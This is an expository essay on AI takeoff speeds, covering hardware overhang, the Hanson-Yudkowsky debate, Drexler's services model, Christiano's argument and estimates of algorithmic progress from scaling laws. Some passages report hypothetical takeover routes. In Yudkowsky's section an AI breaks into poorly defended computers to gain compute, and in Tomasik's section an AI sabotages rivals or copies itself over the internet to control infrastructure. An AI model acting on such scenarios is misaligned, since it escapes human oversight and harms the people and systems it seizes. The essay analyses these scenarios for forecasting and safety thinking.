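1. An AI can do more if it has more hardware. It can think faster, run in a larger version, or run as many copies.
2. If hardware is the bottleneck, someone builds the first human-level AI as soon as a leading project can afford the machine. There is little spare computing power for extra copies, so growth has to wait for new hardware.
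3. If software is the bottleneck, hardware passes the level needed and goes on improving while researchers search for the program. When they find it, they have a hardware overhang and can run many copies, or very fast ones, straight away.
4. An early arrival therefore suggests a slow start, and a late arrival suggests a sudden one.

Suppose the price of computing halves every 18 months. If the program arrives just as a laboratory can afford to run one copy, the same budget will pay for about a thousand copies 15 years later. If the program arrives 15 years after that point, the laboratory can start about a thousand copies on the first day, and if it arrives 30 years after, about a million. Salamon (2011) made the related point that a late program might run far faster than human speed from the beginning.

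Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth. If he is right, the claim that AGI is mainly a software problem counts against the claim that the transition will be gradual. He also thought a sudden transition would be more dangerous, because it would leave little time to make the systems safe and would reward whoever cut corners to be first.

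The argument assumes that the first working program will be fairly efficient. A program that needs a thousand times more computation than the estimate for a human brain would use up the whole surplus from 15 years of delay. First versions are often inefficient, and Moravec expected the early ones to be "inefficient kludges". Better versions would then free up the surplus, perhaps quickly, though the pace would depend on further research.

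A more basic reply is that researchers need computing power to find the program. Moravec argued in 1976 that faster machines would let people test rival schemes by experiment and leave more of the programming to the computer, and that the results would improve the tools used for the next round. If each picture takes two days, as in McCarthy's example, a researcher can wait to see a finished program work once, but a program that had to learn from a million pictures would need about 5,000 years. According to Moravec, programs that read printed text on 10-MIPS computers relied on hand-made descriptions of letter shapes. At 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, so the extra power replaced some of the programmer's work.

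If this is right, people use hardware to search for the software instead of leaving machines idle while they think, and they find it when the search becomes affordable. The long wait in step 3, during which surplus machines accumulate, may never happen.

That weakens the argument for a sudden transition but doesn't refute it, because searching for a program can take far more computing power than running it. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robot software on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computer inside a robot, then copy the result into every machine they sold. Once training ended, such a supercomputer could run about a thousand copies. An overhang can therefore exist even if nobody waited for the software, and its size depends on how much more computation it takes to develop a program than to run it.

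### Grace's study of six domains

A hardware overhang of the first kind also requires an important software advance to be missing for years and then arrive all at once. If software improves in small steps, people use each improvement as it arrives, and little surplus hardware accumulates. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) examined how software had improved. She was a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wanted evidence about how an intelligence explosion might unfold.

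Grace collected existing records from competitions, rating lists and developers' own tests. Where old and new programs had run on the same machine, she counted the difference in performance as algorithmic progress. Elsewhere, she subtracted the estimated contribution of faster hardware from the total improvement. Her domains were game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research, machine learning and Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which means finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true.

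| Task | Pace of improvement | Hardware's part |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, industrial and handcrafted problems | Solving time fell about 19 percent a year, 2007–2011 | Small: same machines until 2011 |
| Chess | About 50 rating points a year over four decades | About half, from noisy data |
| Go | About one handicap stone a year over three decades | About half |
| Factoring | Record grew by about 5.5 digits a year | Unclear |
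| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
| Some whole-number optimisation problems | Speed roughly doubled each year | None: old and new programs ran on modern machines |
| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

Overall, Grace found that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. Software therefore accounted for between a third and a half of the progress on these tasks, so the progress was not mainly due to software.

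Progress was mostly incremental, and fairly smooth over periods of several years. This supports a gradual path better than Shulman and Sandberg's picture of a long wait for one insight. But in chess, almost all the improvement after 2006 came in a single jump in 2008. And one SAT problem that solvers could not finish in 3,000 seconds in 1998 took 2.9 seconds in 2001, although the researcher who reported it had picked his examples to show rapid progress. Progress that is smooth on average can therefore still seem sudden to someone waiting for one particular ability.

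The SAT results are also an early hint that improvement depends on scale. Solvers became 24 percent faster each year on industrial and handcrafted problems that had first taken more than 100 seconds, but only 9 percent faster on those that had first taken less than a second.

Grace called her study a collection of "first glances", and it has considerable limits. People tend to report on algorithms that have improved a lot. The physics figures came from a document arguing for more funding for such simulations, and the optimisation problems attracted attention partly because progress on them had been fast. Grace also expected easily measured qualities to improve faster than vague ones. All the tasks were narrow and had working programs at the start, so the results provide little evidence about how people find a program for something no machine can yet do. The machine-learning evidence also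 soon became dated, as AI Impacts, a research group that summarised the study, noted in 2017 that the field had since sped up.

Grace also did not measure how much computing power went into finding the better algorithms. An email she quotes from the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun suggests that it could be a lot. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15 percent, when everyone else had about 25 percent. LeCun wrote that the method was his own "good old convolutional net" with a few tricks, and credited the success to a very efficient version for graphics chips. This version let the team train a model in about a week on one machine and spend eight months trying improvements. A comparison on fixed hardware would count those improvements as algorithmic progress, even though the team could hardly have found them without the faster chips.

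## 2008 to 2019: one self-improving program or an economy of deployed software

Once somebody has a working general program, it might improve itself inside one laboratory until it is far ahead of everyone else's, or it might spread through the economy and improve along with the rest of it. Robin Hanson, the economist who had questioned Moravec's forecasts, argued about this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in blog posts in late 2008. The institute later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI going very quickly from weak to overwhelmingly capable.

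Yudkowsky and Hanson both thought AI lacked the necessary software. Yudkowsky believed that hardware was far ahead of AI theory and that a few deep insights could close the gap. Hanson believed that AI systems knew too little and that people would have to accumulate the missing knowledge piece by piece.

### Yudkowsky's case for a single program

Yudkowsky argues that evolution produced the human brain and people used it to develop science, but science has hardly changed the brain's design. An AI that understood its own code, he argues, could improve the intelligence it uses to make improvements.

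Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, compared self-improvement to reinvesting the interest from a bond. If the owner spends the interest, the total return grows linearly (dy/dt = m). If the owner buys more bonds with it, the return grows exponentially (dy/dt = my). Human knowledge had already grown roughly exponentially with brains of a fixed design, so he thought it would be odd if growth stayed roughly exponential once the brains improved too.

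Yudkowsky accepted that self-improvement can also stall. An optimising compiler, which rewrites programs to make them run faster, can speed itself up once but gains nothing more after that. Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that modified its own rules of thumb, made some progress and then stalled. He concluded that a self-improving AI would either stall or improve explosively, and that gradual improvement would require an "exactly right law of diminishing returns".

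The mathematics leaves more room for a gradual path than he suggested. Let y be a program's ability, starting at 1, and let dy/dt = y^p, where p measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress. One unit of time is how long the program would take to double its ability if it kept improving at its starting pace.

| p | Ability after 1 unit | After 1.9 units | After 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
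| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 22,000 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | Infinite since 2 units |

For any p between 0 and 1, such as 0.5, returns diminish but the program never stalls. Only values above 1 produce a runaway. One reader objected that Yudkowsky couldn't call the gradual path unlikely while also denying that anyone could predict the trajectory. Yudkowsky replied that one can estimate the size of the keyhole an asteroid must pass through to hit Earth without knowing where the asteroid will go. That is fair, but in this simple model quite a wide range of p values produces gradual improvement.

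Yudkowsky also expected insight to produce a discontinuity, once an AI could do AI theory, which he pictured as being able to rewrite the standard textbook. He saw a possible precedent in human evolution. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times, yet only humans built a technological civilisation. He called this a light suggestion of a discontinuity, because the human and chimpanzee lines had separated long enough ago for many small changes to add up.

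*Hard Takeoff* also relies on hardware. Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that needs fifty years to make its planned improvements. It then gets 10,000 times the computing power by breaking into poorly defended computers on the internet or renting machines legally. Even if that makes it only ten times as fast at improving itself, the fifty years shrink to five, and each later improvement runs on 10,000 times as much hardware. This route to a sudden takeoff requires a hardware overhang, meaning a large supply of existing computing power that the AI can take over or rent.

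Yudkowsky expected the gains to stay with one project for two reasons. AI researchers in 2008 used incompatible designs, and two programs that had each learned what an apple is would store the idea in different forms. Developers could get raw data from elsewhere but hardly ever bought ready-made knowledge. Changes to a program's own code would be even harder to sell to a rival with different code.

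He also thought small leads would grow. Suppose a team runs simulated human researchers that think 10,000 times as fast as people. A one-hour lead gives the team more than a year of extra work. If the team uses it to reach 100,000 times human speed, the next hour provides eleven years of work. In the debate with Hanson, he contrasted this with the computer industry of the time, where a laboratory result could not matter much until someone built a new factory. He expected a takeoff to last weeks or hours, but said his argument would still hold if it took two years.

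### Hanson's case for many contributors

Hanson used Douglas Engelbart's work as a past example of a project that tried to improve its own tools. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 his group publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before most people had heard of them. Hanson thought that if a head start in self-improvement could ever let a small group pull far ahead of the world, Engelbart's group should have been a good candidate. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson thought the group failed to pull ahead because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that the tools had not changed the team's brains, so the cycle of self-improvement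 was never strong enough.

Much of the dispute was about architecture versus content. Hanson defined architecture as a system's most important and least modular features, and content as its small, modular ones. If AIs improve mainly by gathering content, and developers share it, the whole industry can grow fast without any single project getting far ahead. He calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply its ability by about a million. But he thought an AI would have to be roughly ten billion times as capable as one person to take over the world, a figure he got by rounding up the world's population. Starting from human level, that would take about 33 such insights, and Hanson saw no sign in AI research of so many powerful insights close together.

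Yudkowsky replied that human thinking has many visible flaws, and that scientists could do at least a thousand times better if they stopped chasing false leads and clinging to silly ideas. Hanson wasn't persuaded, and said he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

Hanson responded to the problem of incompatible designs by pointing out that new technologies usually start in many forms and then settle on a few. Steam-powered cars disappeared, and makers who stuck with odd standards ended up on the margins. He expected AI developers to agree on standards and share improvements once they had paying customers. In a 1999 essay, he had argued that futurists underestimate how much any advanced technology depends on technology developed by others. The same essay predicted that software might "slowly get smarter, and be collectively much smarter than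 people" long before anyone built a single module that could pass Turing's test. This is an early statement of the deployment claim, although the order has turned out differently, since single programs learned to converse like people first.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander's account of these disputes, likens Hanson's view to the Industrial Revolution, where gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Hanson still expected rapid change. Based on past speedups in economic growth, he thought that sometime in the next century the world might move, over several years, to a growth rate 100 to 1,000 times higher. In Yudkowsky's paraphrase, the economy would double every month instead of every sixteen years. Hanson's takeoff is gradual mainly in that many people and firms take part in it.

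Yudkowsky's best reply was that AIs as a group could get far ahead of people even if they traded every improvement with one another. People could hardly install those improvements in their own brains, so humanity would be like a country "that no one can invest in". He said it is much easier to argue that no AI gets far ahead of the others than that AIs together won't get far ahead of people. Hanson expected people to keep a place in such an economy, because AIs would depend on the same laws and property rights to keep peace among themselves. His argument is about whether people would be safe, and in making it he conceded that AIs together could be far more capable than people.

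Deep learning later surprised both sides. Yudkowsky had recalled answering "emphatically not" when someone asked whether he used neural networks, and Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to reach human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. Each was partly right about how much AI developers would share. Most developers settled on one design, the transformer, but the leading laboratories still train their own models instead of buying what their rivals' models have already learned.

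Yudkowsky had also listed developments that his theory ruled out. In one, programmers would improve an AI that mostly didn't modify itself, and its ability would rise smoothly to human level and then modestly beyond, without an intelligence explosion. So far, language models have followed that path much more closely than the one he expected.

In 2013 Yudkowsky restated the dispute in economic terms in a technical report, which he and Hanson include in the book. The central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much thinking ability a mind gains by using its thinking to build larger, faster or better-designed minds. It corresponds to k in Turing's comparison with an atomic pile, where k is the number of further ideas that each idea leads to.

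Yudkowsky looked for evidence in the evolution of the human brain, the history of chess programs and the improvement of computer chips, but all of it is ambiguous. For example, chips improved exponentially while engineers' brains stayed the same, which looks like a high return on thought, but the industry also kept adding engineers and money. He proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and say which curves they think the historical record rules out. This improved on arguing from analogies, but the thinkers in these cases could not redesign themselves, so using the curves still requires extrapolating beyond anything observed.

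### Hall's argument for trade

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall objected to the idea that a new AI would single-handedly improve everything it depends on. As Tomasik summarises the argument, an AI that tried to become a world power this way would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, with all their natural resources and machinery. It would do better to specialise in what it does best, sell that service, and buy everything else it needs.

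Suppose an AI relies on ten equally important technologies, such as chips, memory and power supplies, and outside firms improve each of them by 20 percent a year. The AI can improve one of them by 50 percent a year if it puts all its effort there, or all ten by about 4 percent each if it spreads its effort evenly. An AI that makes everything itself therefore improves by about 4 percent a year, while one that specialises and buys the other nine improves by about 23 percent.

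The result changes if the AI can improve all ten technologies faster than the rest of the world can. But such an AI already outperforms the leading firms in ten industries, so making this argument means assuming the superhuman ability that self-improvement was meant to explain. Trade also has drawbacks, as Yudkowsky noted in 2008. People often do a job themselves because they can't trust a stranger to do it well, and an AI might find outside suppliers too slow or too hard to check. Hall's argument is strongest for an AI near human level, which still has much to gain from what others make.

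### Tomasik's gradual path

Tomasik, writing mostly in 2014, combined Hall's argument with several others to support a soft takeoff. One was the shortage of computing power. Even a perfect recipe for intelligence, such as Hutter's AIXI, needs an enormous amount of hardware, or a long series of shortcuts, to work in the real world. Tomasik expected both the hardware and the shortcuts to arrive gradually.

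He also cited past research, in which almost all innovations in AI had been small steps. He guessed that even human evolution was gradual, since no child was ever vastly more intelligent than its parents. He quoted Hanson, who said that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. Someone who expects a single breakthrough can answer that this record only covers the period before it.

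Tomasik's next reason was that, in his experience, machine-learning algorithms mattered less than the data people trained them on. Google's search engine worked so well largely because it had so many users that even rare queries and misspellings turned up in its logs. A rival with a better algorithm could not quickly overcome this advantage. Hardware, which usually grows steadily, also limits how quickly more data can bring gains. But the company with the most users gets the most data, so this argument supports gradual progress better than it supports progress with many leaders.

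Tomasik thought an AI could spread by becoming "a useful software product that lots of people want to install". He reached this idea through Hall's argument, because a specialised AI would make money by selling a service. The deployment claim starts from the same idea, but it also requires the installed copies to learn from their work and pool what they learn. Tomasik didn't say they would do either.

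He returned to the subject in *Artificial general intelligence as a continuation of existing software and societal trends*, which describes AGI as automation that gradually spreads through all parts of life. Some programs would do particular jobs, such as driving trucks, and others would coordinate and monitor them, as operating systems and firewalls do inside a computer. He cited two steps from narrow toward general ability: a 2015 program that could learn many Atari games, and GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could translate and summarise a little without special training.

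His main intuition was that intelligence, like an economy, depends on many interacting parts. Suppose an economy is the sum of 100 equal parts, and one of them grows by 10,000 percent in a year while the others grow by 2 percent. The total only doubles:

0.01 × 101 + 0.99 × 1.02 ≈ 2.

In this example, adding up the parts delays an explosion by only a year. The fast part makes up half the economy after the first year, and if it grows as much again, the total grows 51-fold in the second. Growth is much more gradual if every part needs the others and one is a poor substitute for another. If the parts are multiplied with equal weights instead of added, the same burst raises the total by only about 7 percent (101^0.01 × 1.02^0.99 ≈ 1.07). The argument therefore depends on whether a sudden gain in one mental ability can substitute for gains in the rest, and Tomasik acknowledged that neither side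 had a knock-down argument.

Tomasik left several other possibilities open. A government might take over AI research and keep its results secret, though he expected its progress would still be gradual. A popular program might quietly sabotage its competitors or break into computers around the world. Even an AI with only human-level intelligence might take control of important infrastructure if it could copy itself over the internet, which he found more plausible than rapid self-improvement. He also did not think a balance between many AIs would necessarily last. Whoever gained central power could reprogram its servants to be loyal, which no king could do, so he thought it plausible that even gradual progress would eventually leave one AI or group in charge.

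### Drexler's services

Tomasik said his position resembled that of Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, although he had read only two summaries of Drexler's work on the subject. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services. A service is an AI system that performs some task for people, such as translating a text or designing a part. In this model, the whole collection of services is generally intelligent if it can also develop new services when people need them. Later writers call a general ability assembled from many systems "patchwork AGI".

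AI research is itself made up of tasks, among them choosing data, designing a system, training it and testing the result. In Drexler's model, developers automate these one after another:

1. Developers use an AI service to find a better training method.
2. They use the method to build better services, including ones that help with research.
3. The new services do more of the next round of research, and do it faster.

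In Drexler's model, the technology improves recursively, but no program has to rewrite itself or aim to become more powerful. People can choose the goals and check the results even as their share of the work shrinks toward zero. Yudkowsky's scenario, by contrast, tied recursive improvement to a single agent. Drexler called automated research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, so his model supports a distributed takeoff more than a gradual one.

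The main objection is that integrated agents might outcompete services. Yudkowsky had made a version of it in 2008, arguing that even one human skill depends on many parts of the mind, so an AI that matched people at biology research but could not learn other jobs would be like a world economy that could make only toasters. An integrated agent can also carry what it learned in one task into the next, and it doesn't lose time or information by handing work from one system to another. Firms that let such an agent run whole projects could beat firms that kept many separate services under human supervision.

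Drexler replied that learning and competence are separable. Developers can train a translation system on texts about everything and use it only to translate, so broad knowledge doesn't require an agent with broad goals. He also argued that any method powerful enough to let an agent improve itself would first speed up ordinary AI research, so by the time someone built a strongly self-improving agent, the rest of the world would already have superintelligent services and the agent would add little.

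Drexler's point about timing is a good answer to the fear that one agent will surprise an unprepared world, but a weaker one to concerns about competition, because customers might prefer an agent even when a set of services could do the same work. He expected agents to be one kind of product but doubted that general ones would offer "compelling value". AI companies have since found many customers for agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Yudkowsky's toaster objection has also held up fairly well, since the best current systems are single broad models rather than collections of narrow specialists. But developers improve these models largely as Drexler described, through a research process outside the deployed product.

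### Christiano's slightly worse version

In his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, argued for continuity on grounds that don't depend on how an AI is built. He reasoned that before anyone has an extremely capable AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one. If the better system would transform the world, the slightly worse one should already be very valuable, and with many firms competing, someone will build and use it. Earlier systems will therefore have already changed the world by the time the best one arrives.

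Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and the world economy usually grows by about 3 percent, so a slow takeoff in his sense would be the fastest economic growth in history. AI would also have large effects earlier than in a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky and Christiano took up this point in a later discussion of the essay, under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress".

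Chimpanzees are the usual counterexample, because they seem only slightly less capable than humans but have had far less effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so there were easy gains to make once that ability began to matter. AI developers, by contrast, work directly on whatever makes a system useful, so they should find such gains earlier.

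A chain reaction of improvements is harder to dismiss. If k in Turing's comparison rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the total rises from 100 to 1,000, so a system with a slightly worse design can have a far smaller effect. Christiano's argument works best if the weaker versions come early enough for people to use them. If firms need two years to adopt a new system and a much better one appears every six months, the economy may show little sign of change until very late, even though the technology has improved in small steps.

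### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts looked for evidence in the history of other technologies and published its main results in 2020. It collected records for nearly forty trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of travel across the Atlantic. For each sudden advance, it calculated how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and one invention added 300, the jump equaled 150 years of progress.

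The researchers found ten events that clearly advanced at least one measure by more than a century of earlier progress, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship far larger than any before it. Large jumps therefore do happen, but they are uncommon. The counts probably overstate how common they are, because the researchers looked for trends in which people suspected a jump.

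Tomasik had suggested that sharp jumps come from insights into fairly simple principles, as with flight and nuclear weapons, and that intelligence has too many parts to advance that way. Nuclear weapons fit his explanation, but the *Great Eastern* was a jump in size that happened because its owners paid for a much bigger ship. An AI developer could similarly produce a jump by spending far more on computing power than anyone had before. A jump on one measure may also change little else. The *Great Eastern* lost money as a passenger ship, and the first Atlantic cable stopped working within weeks.

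## 2012 to 2024: deep learning and the first estimates of each input's share

Before 2012, people who argued about software and hardware had to rely on comparisons with the brain or, as Grace did, on narrow tasks such as chess. Deep learning gave them something better to measure, because researchers could record both the compute that went into a model and how well it performed. The first estimates are now out of date. The newest models they include are from 2023, and they cover pre-training, the phase in which a language model learns to predict text, but not the later training and long chains of reasoning behind current systems. People still use the numbers in arguments, though, and often misquote them.

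### AlexNet

Geoffrey Hinton's team won the 2012 image-recognition contest with a network that became known as AlexNet, after its lead developer, Alex Krizhevsky. Krizhevsky's paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes a network with 60 million parameters, trained on 1.3 million labelled pictures in 1,000 categories.

AlexNet can be seen as a product of faster hardware. Convolutional networks, which learn small pattern detectors and apply them across an image, had been reading handwritten digits since 1989. By 2012, graphics cards were fast enough to train a large one. The team trained AlexNet on two cards made for video games. Its size was limited by the cards' memory and by how long the team was willing to spend on training, and they expected better results simply from waiting for faster hardware.

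Other contestants could have bought the same cards, so hardware alone doesn't explain the result. Krizhevsky's team also wrote the fast program that LeCun credited, chose a type of artificial neuron that trains more quickly, and used a new method to stop the network from memorising its training pictures. Size alone doesn't explain the result either, because removing any one of the five convolutional layers made the network worse, although none of them held more than 1 percent of the parameters. Better training methods can also improve a network without making it larger. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, cite an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy retrained the 1989 digit reader at its original size with modern techniques and cut its error rate by 60 percent.

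Both stories are true, because the advance in vision needed both the fast program and the graphics cards. Dividing the credit between them requires knowing how much more compute the older methods would have taken to do as well, and nobody had measured that in 2012.

### The Bitter Lesson

The AI researcher Richard Sutton saw a pattern in such episodes. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he concluded from 70 years of research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He meant search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning. Researchers tend to work as if the amount of computation were fixed, so they build their own knowledge of a subject into the program, which helps at first. But computation keeps getting cheaper, the hand-built program stops improving, and a simpler method that can use the extra computation overtakes it.

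In chess, most researchers had tried to program human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when a program that relied on massive search beat Kasparov in 1997. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, except that the programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

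Sutton's essay is mostly advice about which software to write, though it is easily read as saying that hardware matters more than software. The General Problem Solver would still have needed a person to write its table of differences even if it had run on a computer a thousand times faster. Sutton wanted programs that discover such things for themselves, much as Turing had wanted a child machine that could be taught. But his argument depends on hardware getting cheaper. He allowed that building in human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve if the available computation stayed constant. The essay therefore offers little support for the idea that software could improve very far on fixed hardware.

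A serious objection is that the lesson has no clear boundary. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist DeLong (2025) asks which problems it applies to. Games suit search and learning because a program can play millions of them and find out at once whether it won, which isn't true of running a company. Even Sutton's example from computer vision is less clear than he suggests. He says modern networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance, but convolution is itself human knowledge about pictures, since it assumes that a cat looks much the same in the left corner as in the right. Earlier vision programs contained far more such knowledge, so the example still broadly supports his argument. But researchers can't use the lesson to predict which assumptions will keep helping as compute grows.

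### Scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured how much language models improve with extra computation, something Sutton had given no figures for. They trained networks with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and recorded each network's loss. The loss is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction.

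When developers choose the model size and the amount of data well, the loss follows a power law:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant of about 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, or a million billion operations a second for a whole day. The formula gives these values:

| Training compute (petaflop-days) | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
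|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7.0 percent |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9.4 percent |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12.1 percent |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15.2 percent |

Every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. The curve can't continue forever, since nobody can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore gives the more general form L = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. It also treats such laws as fits to a limited range of experiments, not universal theorems.

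Because the exponent is so small, lowering the loss even slightly takes a lot more compute. If a new method lowers the loss by 5 percent on the same hardware, getting the same improvement from compute alone would take (1/0.95)^20, or about 2.8 times as much. Kaplan and colleagues found that the shape of a network hardly mattered, because one with 6 wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. By the same formula, though, making up a 3 percent difference takes about 1.8 times the compute.

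A scaling law also holds only for a particular way of building models, and a better way can move the curve. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models, so that with ten times the compute, a model would be about five times as large but train on only about twice as much data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports results from more than 400 training runs suggesting that model size and data should instead grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. To test this, the researchers trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

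This was a very pure software improvement, since it came from dividing the same compute differently. Ho and colleagues later calculated that the new rule reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 at the scale of PaLM, a much larger Google model. But finding the rule took hundreds of training runs, which shows why compute for experiments also matters.

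### The compute needed to match AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, answered the question that AlexNet had left open, but for the years after it. Working at OpenAI, they took mostly public code for later image networks and trained each one until it did as well as AlexNet. The target was to have the right label among the network's five best guesses for 79.1 percent of the test pictures. They then multiplied three numbers to get the compute:

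FLOP per picture × pictures per pass through the data × number of passes.

By 2019, the best network, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It needed 22 times fewer passes, and each pass used half as much compute. Efficiency had therefore doubled about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would have made hardware about 11 times as efficient. An earlier network, GoogLeNet, saved compute only by needing 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, as each pass used more than twice as much compute.

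Hernandez and Brown ran the old and new networks themselves and held the target fixed, which is the great advantage of this method. But the result is sensitive to details. AlexNet was nearly as accurate after 62 passes through the training data as after its full 90, and if its developers had stopped at 62, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. A small change to the training schedule often made the newer networks look two to four times as efficient. The choice of target can matter even more. For another set of image models, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) finds that the compute needed for 60 percent accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88 percent accuracy halved in less than a month.

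Hernandez and Brown thought their factor of 44 probably understated total algorithmic progress. Their count starts with AlexNet, so it omits the compute AlexNet itself saved over earlier methods, which might have needed an enormous amount to match it. They argued that new abilities of this kind could represent a further factor of 100 or more. However, they counted only the compute for the final training run, not the compute used to develop the method. EfficientNet's design, for example, relied heavily on an automated search through possible networks, which also uses compute.

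They also compared efficiency gains from better methods with growth in training compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 300,000, mostly because developers spent more and ran more chips in parallel. Efficiency grew 25-fold, so effective compute grew by a factor of 7.5 million. On a logarithmic scale, software supplied about 20 percent of that growth. Including the speculative factor of 100 raises its share to 38 percent.

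### The estimate from 231 language models

Retraining old models is slow and expensive, so Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, used results that other people had already published. Their method had four steps:

1. They collected more than 400 language models tested on standard collections of text, mainly Wikipedia articles. For 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023, they knew the loss, the publication date, the number of parameters and the amount of training data.
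2. They started from the scaling law in the Chinchilla work, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data.
3. They assumed that better algorithms act like extra parameters and extra data, growing at a constant rate. If t is the time in years, N becomes N·e^(g·t) and D becomes D·e^(h·t), where g and h are the yearly rates of progress.
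4. They looked for the values that best fitted the 231 results. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the two rates add up, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (g + h) years.

Their preferred equation leaves out E because the data couldn't determine it. The central estimates in the first version of the paper, from March 2024, are g ≈ 0.06 and h ≈ 0.90, so the halving time is 0.69 / 0.96 = 0.72 years, or between eight and nine months. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on many random resamplings of the data and got a median of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval corresponds to a gain of 1.8 to 6.3 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a similar range, roughly 2 to 6 times a year.

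In the version Ho and colleagues published at a conference later that year, the preferred equation gives 6.1 months, with a 90 percent interval of 3.3 to 11.3. Combining many equations gives 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5. They saw reason to doubt the very fast rates at the lower end.

The best-known number from the paper is a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. People often attach it to the years 2012 to 2023, which is the span of the sample, but Ho and colleagues calculated it for 2014 to 2023. It follows from halving the required compute every 7.5 months for nine years, since 2^(108/7.5) is about 22,000. Small differences in the halving time build up over so long a period:

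| Halving time | Gain over nine years |
|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 17 million |
| 7.5 months | 22,000 |
| 8.4 months | 7,400 |
| 14.3 months | 190 |
| 22.5 months | 28 |

So the data are consistent with anything from a modest improvement to an enormous one. The sample contains no direct example of a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one. Ho and colleagues warned against concluding that modern methods would let a very small model match a very large one.

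They estimate that physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years. With the 22,000-fold figure, software's share of the growth in effective compute is 42 percent on a logarithmic scale. They also used Shapley values to divide up the improvement in the models' predictions. This technique adds the causes of an improvement in every possible order and averages how much each one contributes. Bigger models and more data accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement, and better algorithms for 5 to 40 percent.

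Algorithms contributed a larger share in the early years. In the first version of the paper, algorithms account for about 41 percent of the improvement between a 2012 network and a 2016 one, but only 7 percent of that between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3, the much larger model OpenAI released in 2020. Ho and colleagues saw no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress, so they thought the most likely reason for the drop was that budgets had started to grow much faster.

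On these figures, software contributed no more than half of the progress in language models, at least during pre-training. The figures fit the claim that progress was gradual better. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the most important invention of the period, improved models as much as using about 7 times the compute would have, or as much as nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. That is small compared with the jumps AI Impacts found in other technologies, which were equal to more than a century of ordinary progress. But this is weak evidence that progress was gradual, because the interval for the transformer estimate runs from 3 to 46 times, and an equation with constant rates of progress can't reveal short bursts.

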